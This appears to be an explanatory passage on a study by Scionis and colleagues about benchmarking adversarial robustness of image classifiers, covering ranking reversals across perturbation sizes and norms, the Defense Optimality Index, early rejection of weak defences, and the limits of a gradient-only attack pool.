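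Some of these changes in ranking probably matter little in practice. At a very small ε the ranking mostly reflects accuracy on clean images, and at a very large ε nearly all networks have robust accuracy close to zero, so a few images can change the order. Scionis and colleagues found just one pair of ℓ∞ networks whose order changed only above the reference ε. RobustBench's ℓ∞ ranking may therefore be more stable at larger ε than the overall figures suggest.

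Some reversals involve large differences, though. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, Wang's 2023 network had 71.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 58.9% for a network that Maini and colleagues trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. At larger budgets, the second network is more robust.

### The Defense Optimality Index

Scionis and colleagues rank networks without choosing an ε by comparing each one with a hypothetical best defence. For each image, this defence's minimum distance is the largest measured on any of the networks. Its curve is called the defence frontier. A network's Defense Optimality Index (DOI) is the area under its curve divided by the area under the defence frontier, or equivalently, its average minimum distance divided by that of the hypothetical defence.

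Take three images and two networks:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Average | DOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.86 |
| Network B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.64 |
| Defence frontier | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 2.33 | 1 |

Network A has the higher DOI because of one very robust image. But at ε = 1.2, B still classifies all three images correctly, while A classifies only one correctly. B is the better choice for somebody who expects attacks of that size.

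The DOI avoids choosing one ε by giving equal weight to every ε up to the end of the defence frontier. Equal weighting is also a choice, and the range may include perturbations large enough to change what a person sees in the picture. Scionis and colleagues accept that an area doesn't show where on the curve a network is robust, and advise users to consider which perturbation sizes matter to them. In the ℓ2 example above, the network by Maini and colleagues has a DOI of 60.4% and Wang's has 59.5%. This is the reverse of their order at the usual budget, but the difference is only 0.9 percentage points.

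Differences between norms are much larger. These are the DOI and rank of three of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks:

| Network | Trained against | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues (2021) | ℓ∞ | 36.0% (13th) | 25.5% (14th) | 54.2% (16th) | 87.7% (1st) |
| Jiang and colleagues (2023) | ℓ1 | 63.4% (3rd) | 81.9% (1st) | 73.9% (3rd) | 43.3% (16th) |
| Maini and colleagues (2020) | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 64.6% (2nd) | 60.0% (3rd) | 60.4% (7th) | 45.6% (15th) |

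A leaderboard for one norm is therefore a poor guide to robustness under another. Even the network trained against three norms ranks low under ℓ∞. On ImageNet, by contrast, three networks by Singh and colleagues (2023) rank near the top under all four norms.

### Rejecting a weak defence early

More queries can only shorten the distances an attack has found, so they can only lower a network's measured curve. Scionis and colleagues use this to save computation. After measuring an established defence with 12,000 queries, a tester first runs the 4,000-query ensemble on a new candidate. If the candidate's curve lies below the established one everywhere, the tester can reject it and skip the other 8,000 queries. If the two curves are close or cross, the tester continues the same run.

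Their example compares a new candidate, the network by Maini and colleagues, with an established defence, the network by Gowal and colleagues, both tested under ℓ∞. At a perturbation size of 8/255, the candidate has 36.0% accuracy after 4,000 queries, and the established network has 66.7% after 12,000.

Scionis and colleagues write that no further queries could reverse such an outcome. This is true only if the established defence's curve stays where it is, but that curve is also an upper bound, and a stronger attack might lower it below the candidate's. If the established defence had obfuscated gradients, for example, a tester could reject a candidate whose robustness was measured accurately because it scored below an inflated result. Early rejection is safe only when testers have already evaluated the established defence thoroughly with other attacks.

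### What the pool leaves out

Scionis and colleagues say their results depend on the chosen attacks and networks. A score of 100% would mean only that an ensemble matches the best attacks in the pool. Adding a stronger attack lowers the frontier and can lower existing scores. If a more robust network is added, the defence frontier rises and the DOI of the other networks falls. Scionis and colleagues have fixed and released a reference pool so that later results remain comparable.

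Building the ensembles also takes far more computation than using them. For each image and network, a single attack with random starts needs 15 runs of 1,000 queries, which alone exceeds the budget of the largest ensemble. Adding a new attack later requires only that attack's own runs.

The most serious gap is that every attack in the pool uses gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the ensembles therefore don't faithfully test defences that obfuscate gradients or contain non-differentiable parts. AutoAttack includes Square Attack for such cases, and Square Attack was the strongest of its four attacks on Xiao's k-winners-take-all network. The greedy method needs only a distance for each image, so it could also include black-box attacks once there is a way to compare the compute their queries use with that of gradient attacks.
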